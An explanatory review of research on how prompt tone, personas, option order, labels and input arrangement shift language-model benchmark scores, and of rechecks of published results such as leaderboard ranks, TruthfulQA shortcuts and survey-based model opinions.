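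In the same follow-up, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) also gave four models 570 MMLU questions in seven tones. The threatening prompts included lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Compared with a neutral prompt, threats lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.3% to 79.3% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89.4% to 90.7%. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell much further, from 82.4% to 71.2%.

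Dobariya and Kumar suggest that GPT-5-nano may treat hostile prompts as attempts to get around its safety rules. They do not say how they scored refusals or replies without a letter, so the 11-point drop could include questions that the model declined to answer. In that case, the threat affected whether the model answered, but not necessarily its ability to find the right option.

Tone changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy only slightly, but had larger effects within subjects. In the five most sensitive subjects, including law and formal logic, accuracy differed by 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tones. Each subject had only ten questions, so the gap is about two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Tone had significant effects on a few humanities tasks, but these effects largely disappeared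 when the tasks were combined.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured the effect on individual questions more carefully by putting each of 198 GPQA questions to GPT-4o 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". Neither phrase had a clear advantage overall, but on single questions the success rate differed by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. These are the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but they are still very unlikely to be due to chance. A user could not predict from the results which phrase would suit a given question.

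The effect of a prompt also depended on what Meincke and colleagues counted as success. Removing an instruction about the format of the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when a question counted as correct only if all 100 replies were right. When a simple majority was enough, the score fell by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction seems to have made the replies more consistent without changing which answer was most common.

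Personas have shown little benefit for strong models on questions with fixed answers. Ku gave the law school admission questions to the same eight thinking models using three prompts: a bare prompt, one that asked for only the answer letter, and one that cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each varied by only 0.2 points across the three prompts. The expert prompt slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on logical reasoning. The large models had little room to improve on these questions, and the test cannot separate the effect of the persona from that of the method.

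A persona can matter more when questions are open-ended. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 such questions across 38 expert roles. The plain prompt did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, which often called for a short explanation in everyday language.

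## How can inputs be arranged so that a bias raises the score?

An evaluator can arrange inputs in two ways to raise a model's score on the same questions. One is to give the model a hint by arranging each input according to the correct answer, or a guess at it, so that the model's bias pulls it towards the correct option more often. The other is to apply one fixed rule to every question, such as placing a reading passage before the question instead of after it. Such a rule carries no information about the answer, but it can make the prompt easier for the model to use.

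Questions made of random words help to distinguish a hint taken from the answer key from better access to the information in a question. The hint can raise the score even on nonsense, whereas better access cannot, because a nonsense question contains nothing to find. Some arrangements fall in between, such as moving the most relevant document to the end of a prompt, which depends on a guess about where the answer is but doesn't single out an answer.

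### Putting right answers where the model tends to choose

The simplest arrangement puts every right answer at the letter a model favours. Zheng and colleagues' answer-moving test, described above for llama-30B, covered six models on MMLU. The table compares each model's score in the original order with its score at the most favourable letter.

| Model | Original order (%) | All right answers at the best letter (%) |
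|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 (A) |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 65.8 (C) |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 64.8 (C) |
| falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 69.1 (D) |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 68.6 (B) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 74.2 (C) |

The instruction-tuned falcon-40B rises from last place to second. Putting the right answers in the same position for all models can still change the ranking. When every right answer is at A, llama-30B scores 68.2% and gpt-3.5-turbo scores 65.3%, although llama-30B was 14 points behind in the original order.

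To arrange inputs so that a bias raises the score, an evaluator needs the answer key and some knowledge of which answer letters the model prefers. These preferences are fairly easy to measure, since Zheng and colleagues found that a model's favourite letters were moderately similar across subjects and benchmarks. But the evaluator has to measure them with the same prompt that the evaluation uses. Llama-30B, for example, avoided C when the prompt had no solved examples and favoured it when there were five.

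These models date from 2023, and the trick gains much less with most large models of 2026. With four options, putting every correct answer under the most favourable letter raises the score over an even placement by at most three quarters of the spread between the best and worst letters. That limit is 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 without examples and about 43 points for the smallest Qwen3 model with five examples, based on Li and colleagues' spreads for direct answers.

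### Solved examples with a pattern in their answers

An evaluator can also create a preference, instead of using one the model already has, by giving all the solved examples the same answer. To measure how large this effect can be, Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words.

Each question has five to twenty words drawn from a list of 10,000, and each of its four options has one to six. One option, chosen at random, counts as correct. A model can't work out the answer, so it should score about 25%.

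Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models with five solved examples in the prompt. In each run, they moved the correct option to the same position in every example and test question. Several models then had median scores above 95%, and no model averaged less than 40%. When the options kept their original random order, every model scored about 25%.

The models differed in how they used the pattern. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning and drew its conclusion from them. Qwen3-8B did not mention them but still consistently scored above 50%. Gemma-3-27b's scores were less consistent, with a median of about 50%.

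Nowak and colleagues also replaced the letters in front of the options with identical dashes, while still asking for a letter as the answer. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B kept high average scores, so the position of the correct option in the list was enough to raise their scores without the letters. Scores fell further when the models had to write out the text of their chosen option, and this requirement became part of a marking method for reducing option bias.

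Following the pattern is a reasonable response to these questions, because the five examples with the same answer are the only evidence available. A person might well draw the same conclusion. NonsenseQA therefore measures whether models can detect and use such a pattern, but not how often they would follow it when it contradicts what they know.

A model that always copies the letter from the examples scores the share of test questions with the right answer at that letter. The original order gave only 25% because the answers were spread evenly over four letters. The score rises to 100% if the evaluator moves every right answer to the copied letter. On a test with 40% of its answers at B, five examples with the answer B would give this model 40% without any knowledge of the subject. This could happen by accident if a benchmark with an uneven answer key also supplies the examples.

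### Sorting options by their similarity to the question

Moving the correct answer to the position a model prefers requires the answer key, but a program can sort the options using only a guess about which is correct. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, put the options most similar to the question first, so that a model's preference for early options would more often favour the right one.

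The experiments used three datasets of short user requests. For each request, the model has to choose the label that describes what the user wants, such as "Change PIN" for "I need a new PIN". CLINC has 3,750 requests and 150 possible labels, BANKING has 3,080 requests and 77 labels, and HWU has 3,080 requests and 54 labels. Within each dataset, every request comes with the same list of labels.

The method represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares tokens by the angle between their embeddings. For a token t_o from an option and a token t_q from the request, the cosine similarity is

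cos(t_o, t_q) = (t_o · t_q) / (‖t_o‖ × ‖t_q‖),

where the numerator is the dot product of the two embeddings and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The similarity of option O to request Q is the average over all pairs of tokens:

Sim(O, Q) = Σ Σ cos(t_o, t_q) / (|O| × |Q|),

where |O| and |Q| are the numbers of tokens. For an option of two tokens and a request of five, this is the average of ten cosines. The program computes this number for every option and puts the highest first. In the main experiments, the embeddings come from the language model under test.

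The table gives accuracy on CLINC for four models, each before and after fine-tuning on instructions or human preferences. The last column shows accuracy when the right label always comes first, an ordering that requires the answer key.

| Model | Unsorted | Sorted by similarity | Right label always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-13B, pretrained | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
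| Llama-3-8B, pretrained | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Sorting the labels raised every model's score. For the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, it closed almost half of the gap between the score with an unsorted list and the score with the right label first. These are small, older models tested on very long lists of options, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the preference for early labels was stronger with 150 labels than with 54. Sorting would raise a large current model's score much less on a four-option test.

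Raimondi and Gabbrielli also report that fine-tuning strengthens the preference for early options, but the table only partly supports this. With fine-tuning, the benefit of having the right label first grew for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B but shrank for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

They tried other orders too, including a list with the most similar option last, a doubled list that ran from most to least similar and back again, and a list with the most similar option at the position where they had measured the model's highest accuracy. The last two helped the weak Llama-2 models, but the simple descending order worked best for the stronger models.

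### What a sorter adds

The effect of a sorter follows from the same formula as before. Take the example model with accuracies of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65 at the four positions, which scores 0.65 on an even test. Suppose a sorter puts the right answer first on 50% of questions, second on 25%, third on 15% and fourth on 10%. The expected score is then

0.50 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.65 ≈ 0.70.

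This calculation assumes that the questions on which the sorter puts the right answer first are no easier or harder for the model than the others, and no more or less likely to flip. It also assumes that the order of the wrong options has no effect.

If the first assumption fails, the result can be very different. In the earlier breakdown of 100 questions, the example model got 50 right in every order, 20 wrong in every order, and 30 right in some orders only. Suppose the sorter puts the right answer first on the 50 questions that the model always gets right. Those questions gain nothing, and the other 50 have their right answers in less favourable places, so the score falls to about 0.60. If the sorter keeps the same placement shares but puts the right answer first on all 30 questions that depend on order, the score rises to 0.80.

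The sorter is also a classifier, because its first option could be used as the answer without the language model. In this example, that answer would be right half of the time. Sorting therefore combines the sorter, with an accuracy of 50%, and the language model, with 65%, into a classifier with about 70%. The sorter's guess influences the model's choice through the position bias.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli report how well the sorter in their main method does alone. With embeddings from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the right CLINC label came first for 10.16% of requests and in the top ten for 33.97%. A random order would give 0.7% and 6.7%. With Mistral-7B's embeddings, the figures were 17.72% and 42.12%. Both sorters are much less accurate than the models they helped, so the models were not just repeating a better classifier's answers.

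When Raimondi and Gabbrielli sorted the labels using embeddings from a separate model trained to compare sentences, instead of Llama-3-8B's own, accuracy on CLINC rose to 0.634, as high as when the right label always came first. A sorter that sometimes ranks a wrong label first could hardly do this well just by moving the right label, so the order of the wrong labels probably matters too. For example, sorting may put the plausible labels at the top, so that the model in effect chooses from a short list.

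But they do not report how often this second sorter put the right label first, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.634 came from the language model. The second sorter also uses another model's knowledge, whereas the main method uses only the tested model's embeddings. For Mistral-7B, the separate model's embeddings worked less well than its own (0.439 against 0.502).

The method depends on right answers being more similar to the question than wrong ones. That is plausible for requests and their labels, but less so for exams, where exam writers make wrong options look attractive. Sorting by similarity might then put the most tempting wrong answer first.

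### Putting the passage before the question

Reading tests give the model a passage, a question and a set of options. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared two orders of these parts in 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Across four reading benchmarks, average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last. Each order is applied to every question, so it gives no hint about the answer.

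Ok and Lee attribute the difference to causal masking. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before the passage, so its representations of the options cannot contain anything from the passage. The last token of the prompt can still draw on both, but the model must then compare the passage with all four options in a single step. When the passage comes first, the representation of each option can already reflect how well that option fits the passage.

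They also tested two other explanations. If models were less used to seeing the passage last, solved examples in that format should have helped, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models forgot the options while reading the passage, they should have had trouble repeating them, but they recalled 94.7% of the options with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The gap nearly disappeared in Dream, a model that generates text differently and can attend in both directions within a block. It was also small, at 2.30 points, in the Flan-T5 models, which read the whole prompt in both directions before answering. Ok and Lee found almost no gap in older two-way models such as BERT, but those models apparently scored close to chance on these tests, so that result is weak evidence about the cause.

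Changes inside the models and to the prompts also support this explanation:

| Arrangement or change | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26 |
| Passage first, with the options prevented from attending to it | 42.46 |
| Passage last | 54.54 |
| Passage last, with option representations copied from the passage-first version | 60.49 |
| Passage last, followed by a second copy of the options | 62.76 |

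Repeating the options recovered more than half of the loss and requires no access to the model's internals. Step-by-step reasoning also helped, cutting the gap from 14.72 points to 7.47, because the model writes its reasoning after reading everything and can use both the passage and the options.

The effect also appeared in a much stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash, without thinking, scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 11.84 points to 1.97, so the order probably matters little when a strong model reasons before answering. If a test already puts the passage first, an evaluator can't gain the 14 points by reordering it, but could lose that much through a careless change of format.

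### Repeating the prompt

A more general way around causal masking is to give the model the whole prompt twice. Every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, whatever the order of the parts. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in 70 combinations of model and test.

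Without reasoning, repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of the 70 and a significant loss in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four significant results in each direction on average. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the causal masking explanation predicts.

The largest gains came from two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the method at its best. In one, the model gets 50 names and has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the gains came from the repeated text, not the extra length.

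When the prompt asked the models to think step by step, repeating the request brought five significant gains, one loss and 22 results with no clear difference. Leviathan and colleagues note that reasoning models often begin by restating the request, so they already produce a second copy. Repetition should therefore matter less for the reasoning models of 2026 than for models that answer immediately.

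Repeating the prompt did not lengthen the models' replies and usually added no measurable delay, although Claude models took longer on very long prompts. *PARTREP* (2026) describes a version that learns which parts of a prompt to repeat, but it must be trained separately for each model.

Repetition can also put documents into a more useful order. Some questions require several steps, each based on a different document. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, gave four small models only the two to four documents needed for each question, in every possible order. The F1 score for word overlap differed by up to 26 points between the best and worst orders. The researchers identified these orders by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a user who didn't know the answer could not have picked the best one.

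If the documents are in the order B, A but the reasoning has to go from A to B, repeating them gives B, A, B, A, which contains A followed by B. Repeating k documents k times produces every possible order somewhere in the sequence. Yu and colleagues used at most three copies to limit computation and gained up to 30 F1 points on one dataset with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Placing solved examples and documents

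Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the solved examples in a prompt, without changing their content, could change accuracy dramatically. Ok and Lee point out that this work did not explain why some orders were better. The label of the last example can act as a hint, as it did for GPT-3 with film reviews, but the order may also affect how well the model understands the task. Whatever the reason, an evaluator who tries many orders and keeps the one with the highest test score is using the answer key to choose.

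The position of the examples as a group matters less. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models with the examples in different places relative to the instructions and the user's message. Putting the examples at the start of the prompt worked best, with gains of up to 6 points. Small models were the most sensitive to position.

An evaluator can move the relevant documents to the start or end of a long prompt, where many models use them better. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) asked models to summarise the information on a topic in about 100 documents and to cite the sources. The scores, out of 100, combine coverage of the main points with citation accuracy.

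| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

In a test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o's score more than doubled when the relevant documents came last, while Gemini did best when they came first. The three models tested are now old. The researchers had also written the documents with an AI model and knew exactly which ones were relevant.

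A real application relies on a search system to find relevant documents, which can cancel the benefit of arranging the inputs. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, using passages from ordinary search programs. They first measured how strongly an irrelevant passage leads a model to answer from that passage when the model should decline. For more than 60% of questions, the top ten search results included at least one highly distracting passage.

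Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged the top five passages in several ways. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Search order | Random order | Likely relevant passages in the best positions | Likely distractors in the weakest positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
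| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement was significantly better than a random order. The passages that a search program ranks highest are the most likely to contain the answer, but also the most likely to mislead the model. Moving them to a favoured position strengthens both effects.

This result does not rule out gains in longer prompts, because position had little effect with only five passages. In a controlled test with one relevant passage and four harmless ones, moving the relevant passage changed Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.7 points. With the relevant passage first, putting a highly distracting passage last lowered accuracy by more than twice as much, from 80.8% to 72.9%. For short lists of search results, better search is therefore likely to help more than a better order.

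### Correcting attention directly

Instead of moving a document to a place that receives more attention, a developer can change the attention itself. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, treat the attention that a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its position:

attention(document, position) = relevance(document) + bias(position) + noise.

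One way to estimate position bias is to put a meaningless dummy document at each position and measure the attention it receives. Subtracting this from a real document's attention gives an estimate of its relevance, apart from a constant shared by all documents. Suppose the first document receives 0.09 and the tenth 0.05, while the dummy receives 0.08 in first place and 0.02 in tenth. The corrected values are 0.01 and 0.03, so the tenth document is more relevant even though it received less attention.

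In a test with 20 documents and the relevant one in the middle, raw attention ranked that document among the top three for 21% of questions, compared with 68% after correcting for position. The models had responded to the document's relevance, but the effect of position had hidden this.

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the models' attention to match the corrected values. When the relevant document was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points in two 7-billion-parameter models. Reordering the documents also helped in these tests, but it depends on ranking them correctly. Using both methods together gave the best results. The correction is slower than normal generation because it requires additional runs for each document position. It also requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial models cannot apply it.

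The corrected values might also guide reordering with little computation. An older method, attention sorting, repeatedly measures the attention each document receives and moves the documents with the most attention to the end. If repetition is necessary only because position distorts the measurements, one pass should be enough once the distortion is corrected. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, using two models based on Llama 2 and prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

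| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct (%) | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83 | 35.83 |
| One pass, raw attention | 94.83 | 47.17 |
| One pass, corrected attention | 94.83 | 55.83 |
| Five passes, raw attention | 95.50 | 70.67 |

The correction changed nothing for the first model, because one ordinary pass already moved the relevant document almost to the end. For the second model, which strongly favours the end of the prompt, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five.

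An automated research system designed and ran this study, with human review. It chose the correction's settings on the same questions it used for the final scores. That should have favoured the correction, which makes the correction's failure to match five sorting passes more convincing. However, both models are old, and Tang and colleagues did not test why repeated sorting helps. One possibility is that each pass moves the relevant document to where the model can recognise it more clearly, which makes the next measurement more accurate in a way that a correction applied after a single reading cannot.

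## Which published results changed when order and labels were controlled?

Researchers have rechecked several well-known results by shuffling the options, replacing the labels or hiding the question. The opinions that earlier studies attributed to language models largely disappeared, and models in the middle of one leaderboard changed rank. Large differences between strong and weak models mostly remained. Most of the models in these rechecks date from 2024 or earlier, so many of the figures are out of date.

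### Ranks on a leaderboard

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024) tested how much small changes to MMLU altered a ranking of 11 open models. They replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, put every right answer at B, or scored the text of each option without showing the model the other options. Some models moved by as many as eight places.

Some of these changes are not controls. Putting every right answer at B replaces an even arrangement with an uneven one, and hiding the other options changes the task. In the fairest test, Alzahrani and colleagues randomly shuffled the answer options for about 300 questions across three subjects, after rewriting answers such as "Both A and B" that would make no sense in a new order. After the shuffle, Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth and Llama2-13b-chat rose from joint ninth to fifth. Yi-34b and Llama2-70b stayed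 first and second.

Alzahrani and colleagues report an agreement of 0.564 between the two rankings, on a scale from 0 (reversed) to 1 (identical). However, the ranks they list give about 0.83 on the same scale, because 45 of the 55 pairs of models kept their order, nine swapped and one began as a tie.

Many of the original ranks were also unreliable, because only 6.3 points separated third place from eighth, and a score near 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of almost 3 points. Yi-6b's loss of 8.3 points is harder to attribute to chance. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that some models had overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but they could not check this without the training data.

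All 11 models are from 2023. The closest replication with newer models is Ku's shuffled law school test, in which the total scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 barely changed.

### What a loss after shuffling means

*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy for all ten open models tested. The relative loss ranged from 6.2% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B (80.3 to 75.3) to 27.2% for the instruction-tuned Falcon-40B (54.7 to 39.8).

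The second number in each pair counts only the questions that a model answered correctly both in the original order and in a shuffled one, averaged over two shuffles, so it can never exceed the original score. Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 30 right in half of all orders. It scores about 65 in any random order, but on average it gets only 50 + 30 × 0.25 = 57.5 questions right in both of two random orders. Gupta and colleagues' metric would show a loss of 11.5%, although the model's accuracy had not changed.

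A fall in ordinary accuracy after shuffling would be more informative. Position bias alone should not cause one, since a random shuffle leaves MMLU's right answers evenly spread across positions. If accuracy falls anyway, the published order must have helped the model. The model may have seen the test during training and learned which letter goes with which question. Or the published order may be easier to read, since Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU had its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling can also spoil options that refer to each other.

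Gupta and colleagues' metric cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not count the questions that a model gets right only after the shuffle. Counting losses and gains separately would show whether the published order helped. Reversing a list of numerical options would then help distinguish the effect of memory from that of logical order, since 3, 2, 1, 0 is still in order but puts the right answer at a different letter.

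In Alzahrani and colleagues' shuffle, ordinary accuracy fell for seven of the 11 models and rose for four, with an average loss of about two points. The published order may have helped the models slightly, but with so few questions the difference could also be chance.

### Passing a truth test without the question

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Many evaluators use a multiple-choice version with one right answer and four or five wrong ones. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on this version without using the question (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, 2025).

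One rule discards any option that repeats or implies another, since only one answer can be right. For example, if two options say in different words that a song is about cannabis, neither can be the answer. The other rule picks the odd one out. When Turner and Kurzeja had a Gemini model apply the rules, it scored 66.6% on TruthfulQA, against 22.4% for random guessing. The rules work because many of the wrong answers are paraphrases of each other. These answers were originally written to help mark free-form responses, where paraphrases are useful.

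The creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025). They argued that earlier results were probably still valid because nearly all models scored higher on the new version, whereas capable models should have scored higher with the extra options if those had given useful hints. This is weak evidence because guessing alone gives 50% with two options and about 20% with five. A model could have gained a good deal from the paraphrases among the extra options and still scored higher on the new version.

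The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It answered 83% of questions outside its training set correctly.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a much simpler classifier that knows only six features of an answer:

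- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are
- how varied the vocabulary is

This classifier distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Most of its success came from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

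In TruthfulQA, negation is an informative cue because "no" is often the correct response to a misconception. To test whether it could also mislead, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the features of a typical true one. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of several language models. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B, trained on all of TruthfulQA, chose the true answer in 26.7% of the new pairs. When it was trained without the TruthfulQA pairs whose features most clearly revealed the true answer, it chose correctly in 45.0%.

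These results show that a classifier can learn the shortcuts, but not that a chat model uses them when it sees the whole question, as Chandak and colleagues also point out.

### Memory or a pattern in the options?

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, investigated why models can answer without seeing the question. They gave 17 open models only the answer options from six benchmarks and asked for the correct one. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU, almost twice the score expected from guessing.

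Cao and colleagues first shuffled the options. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, from 38.37% to 38.19%, so position bias was not the reason. The result is also evidence that the models had not memorised the letters of the right answers, which is relevant to the losses in Gupta and colleagues' test.

The next test replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions, and Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell to 35.3%. If the model had been choosing the right answers only because they were more familiar than the wrong ones, it should have kept choosing them.

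Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the test questions of 15 MMLU subjects. Its accuracy without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others. They conclude that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the models' training data.

The experiments don't establish that conclusion, because they show that training on a test can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the 17 models. Replacing the wrong options also removes the links between them, which an odd-one-out rule depends on. The gain of almost 9 points in the other 15 subjects suggests that Llama-2-7B had learned something general about right answers.

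Chandak and colleagues' classifier supports this second explanation. Without the question, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options are easier to tell from the right answer. Memory and patterns in the options probably both contribute.

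Chandak and colleagues also tried the reverse, showing the question without the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference. On hard problems from MATH, they compared several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based check of its written answers. On their measure of agreement, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without options. Answer matching reached 0.97, even with a matching model of just 1.7 billion parameters. On the benchmarks where they compared several models, switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the ranking.

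### Opinions that depended on the order

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. They found that models without instruction tuning gave answers closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 25 questions from a yearly US Census Bureau survey. As a control, the researchers put the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the probability of each answer.

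With the options in their usual order, the models seemed to differ. After averaging over option orders, models without instruction tuning gave nearly the same probability to every answer, whatever the question. Most people answer "no" when the survey asks whether they have given birth in the past year, but these models split about evenly between "yes" and "no". The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but were not consistently closer to the population's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

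An even split of this kind can also come from a model that always chooses A, whatever the question, when each answer appears as option A equally often. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds balanced views.

The even split explains why models seemed to resemble some groups more than others. The researchers measured the distance between a model's answers and a group's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

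KL = Σ R(a) × ln(R(a) / C(a)),

where R(a) is the model's probability for answer a and C(a) is the share of the group that gives it. If a model splits 50 to 50, its distance from a group that splits 55 to 45 is 0.005. Its distance from a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.51, about a hundred times as large. The model looks closer to the first group only because that group is divided. Santurkar and colleagues used a different distance, but the pattern was the same in their polls. The groups that they had found closest to the models were those with the most even answers within their categories.

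In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They compared three sets of objective questions with three sets about values and political views. For each question, they measured consistency as the share of prompt versions for which a model gave its most common answer, so a consistency of 1 means that the answer never changed.

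| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average over all changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinions were less stable under every kind of change, but only slightly when just synonyms changed. The figures for option order may be unreliable, because Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched new labels to the original options but are less clear about reordered options. If they compared letters instead of content, a model with a perfectly stable opinion would look inconsistent. The low consistency of 0.485 for objective questions suggests they may have done this, because any question that a model answers correctly in every order scores 1 when content is compared. The measure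 also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move from "agree" to "disagree".

Another control is to measure the same trait with opposite statements. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" will usually disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. In people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated between −0.69 and −0.82. In the models, they correlated between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite.

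GYROval tests the cultural values of 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of its 224 scenarios offers two defensible choices, and a model's score is the share of its choices that express, for example, secular rather than religious values. Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable across topics, roles, sampling temperatures and two languages, even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

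In their main test, Didenko and colleagues presented each item's two options in only one order. The counted choice came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher under every topic and in both languages, and the ranking would look stable because of that tendency. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are lost. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some of the models with both orders.

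### Rankings that survived

It is hard to say how often controlling for order and labels changes a conclusion, because researchers have more reason to publish a recheck when it does. But some of the studies that report changed results also contain rankings that barely changed.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most revealed the correct answer from the two-option TruthfulQA until their six-feature classifier was right only 52.2% of the time. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. The rankings of 14 open models on the full and reduced versions had a correlation of 0.915. For random subsets of the same size, the average correlation with the full version was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915. Removing the revealing pairs therefore changed the ranking only slightly more than removing random pairs did. The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-14B, so the result may not hold for the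 leading models of 2026.

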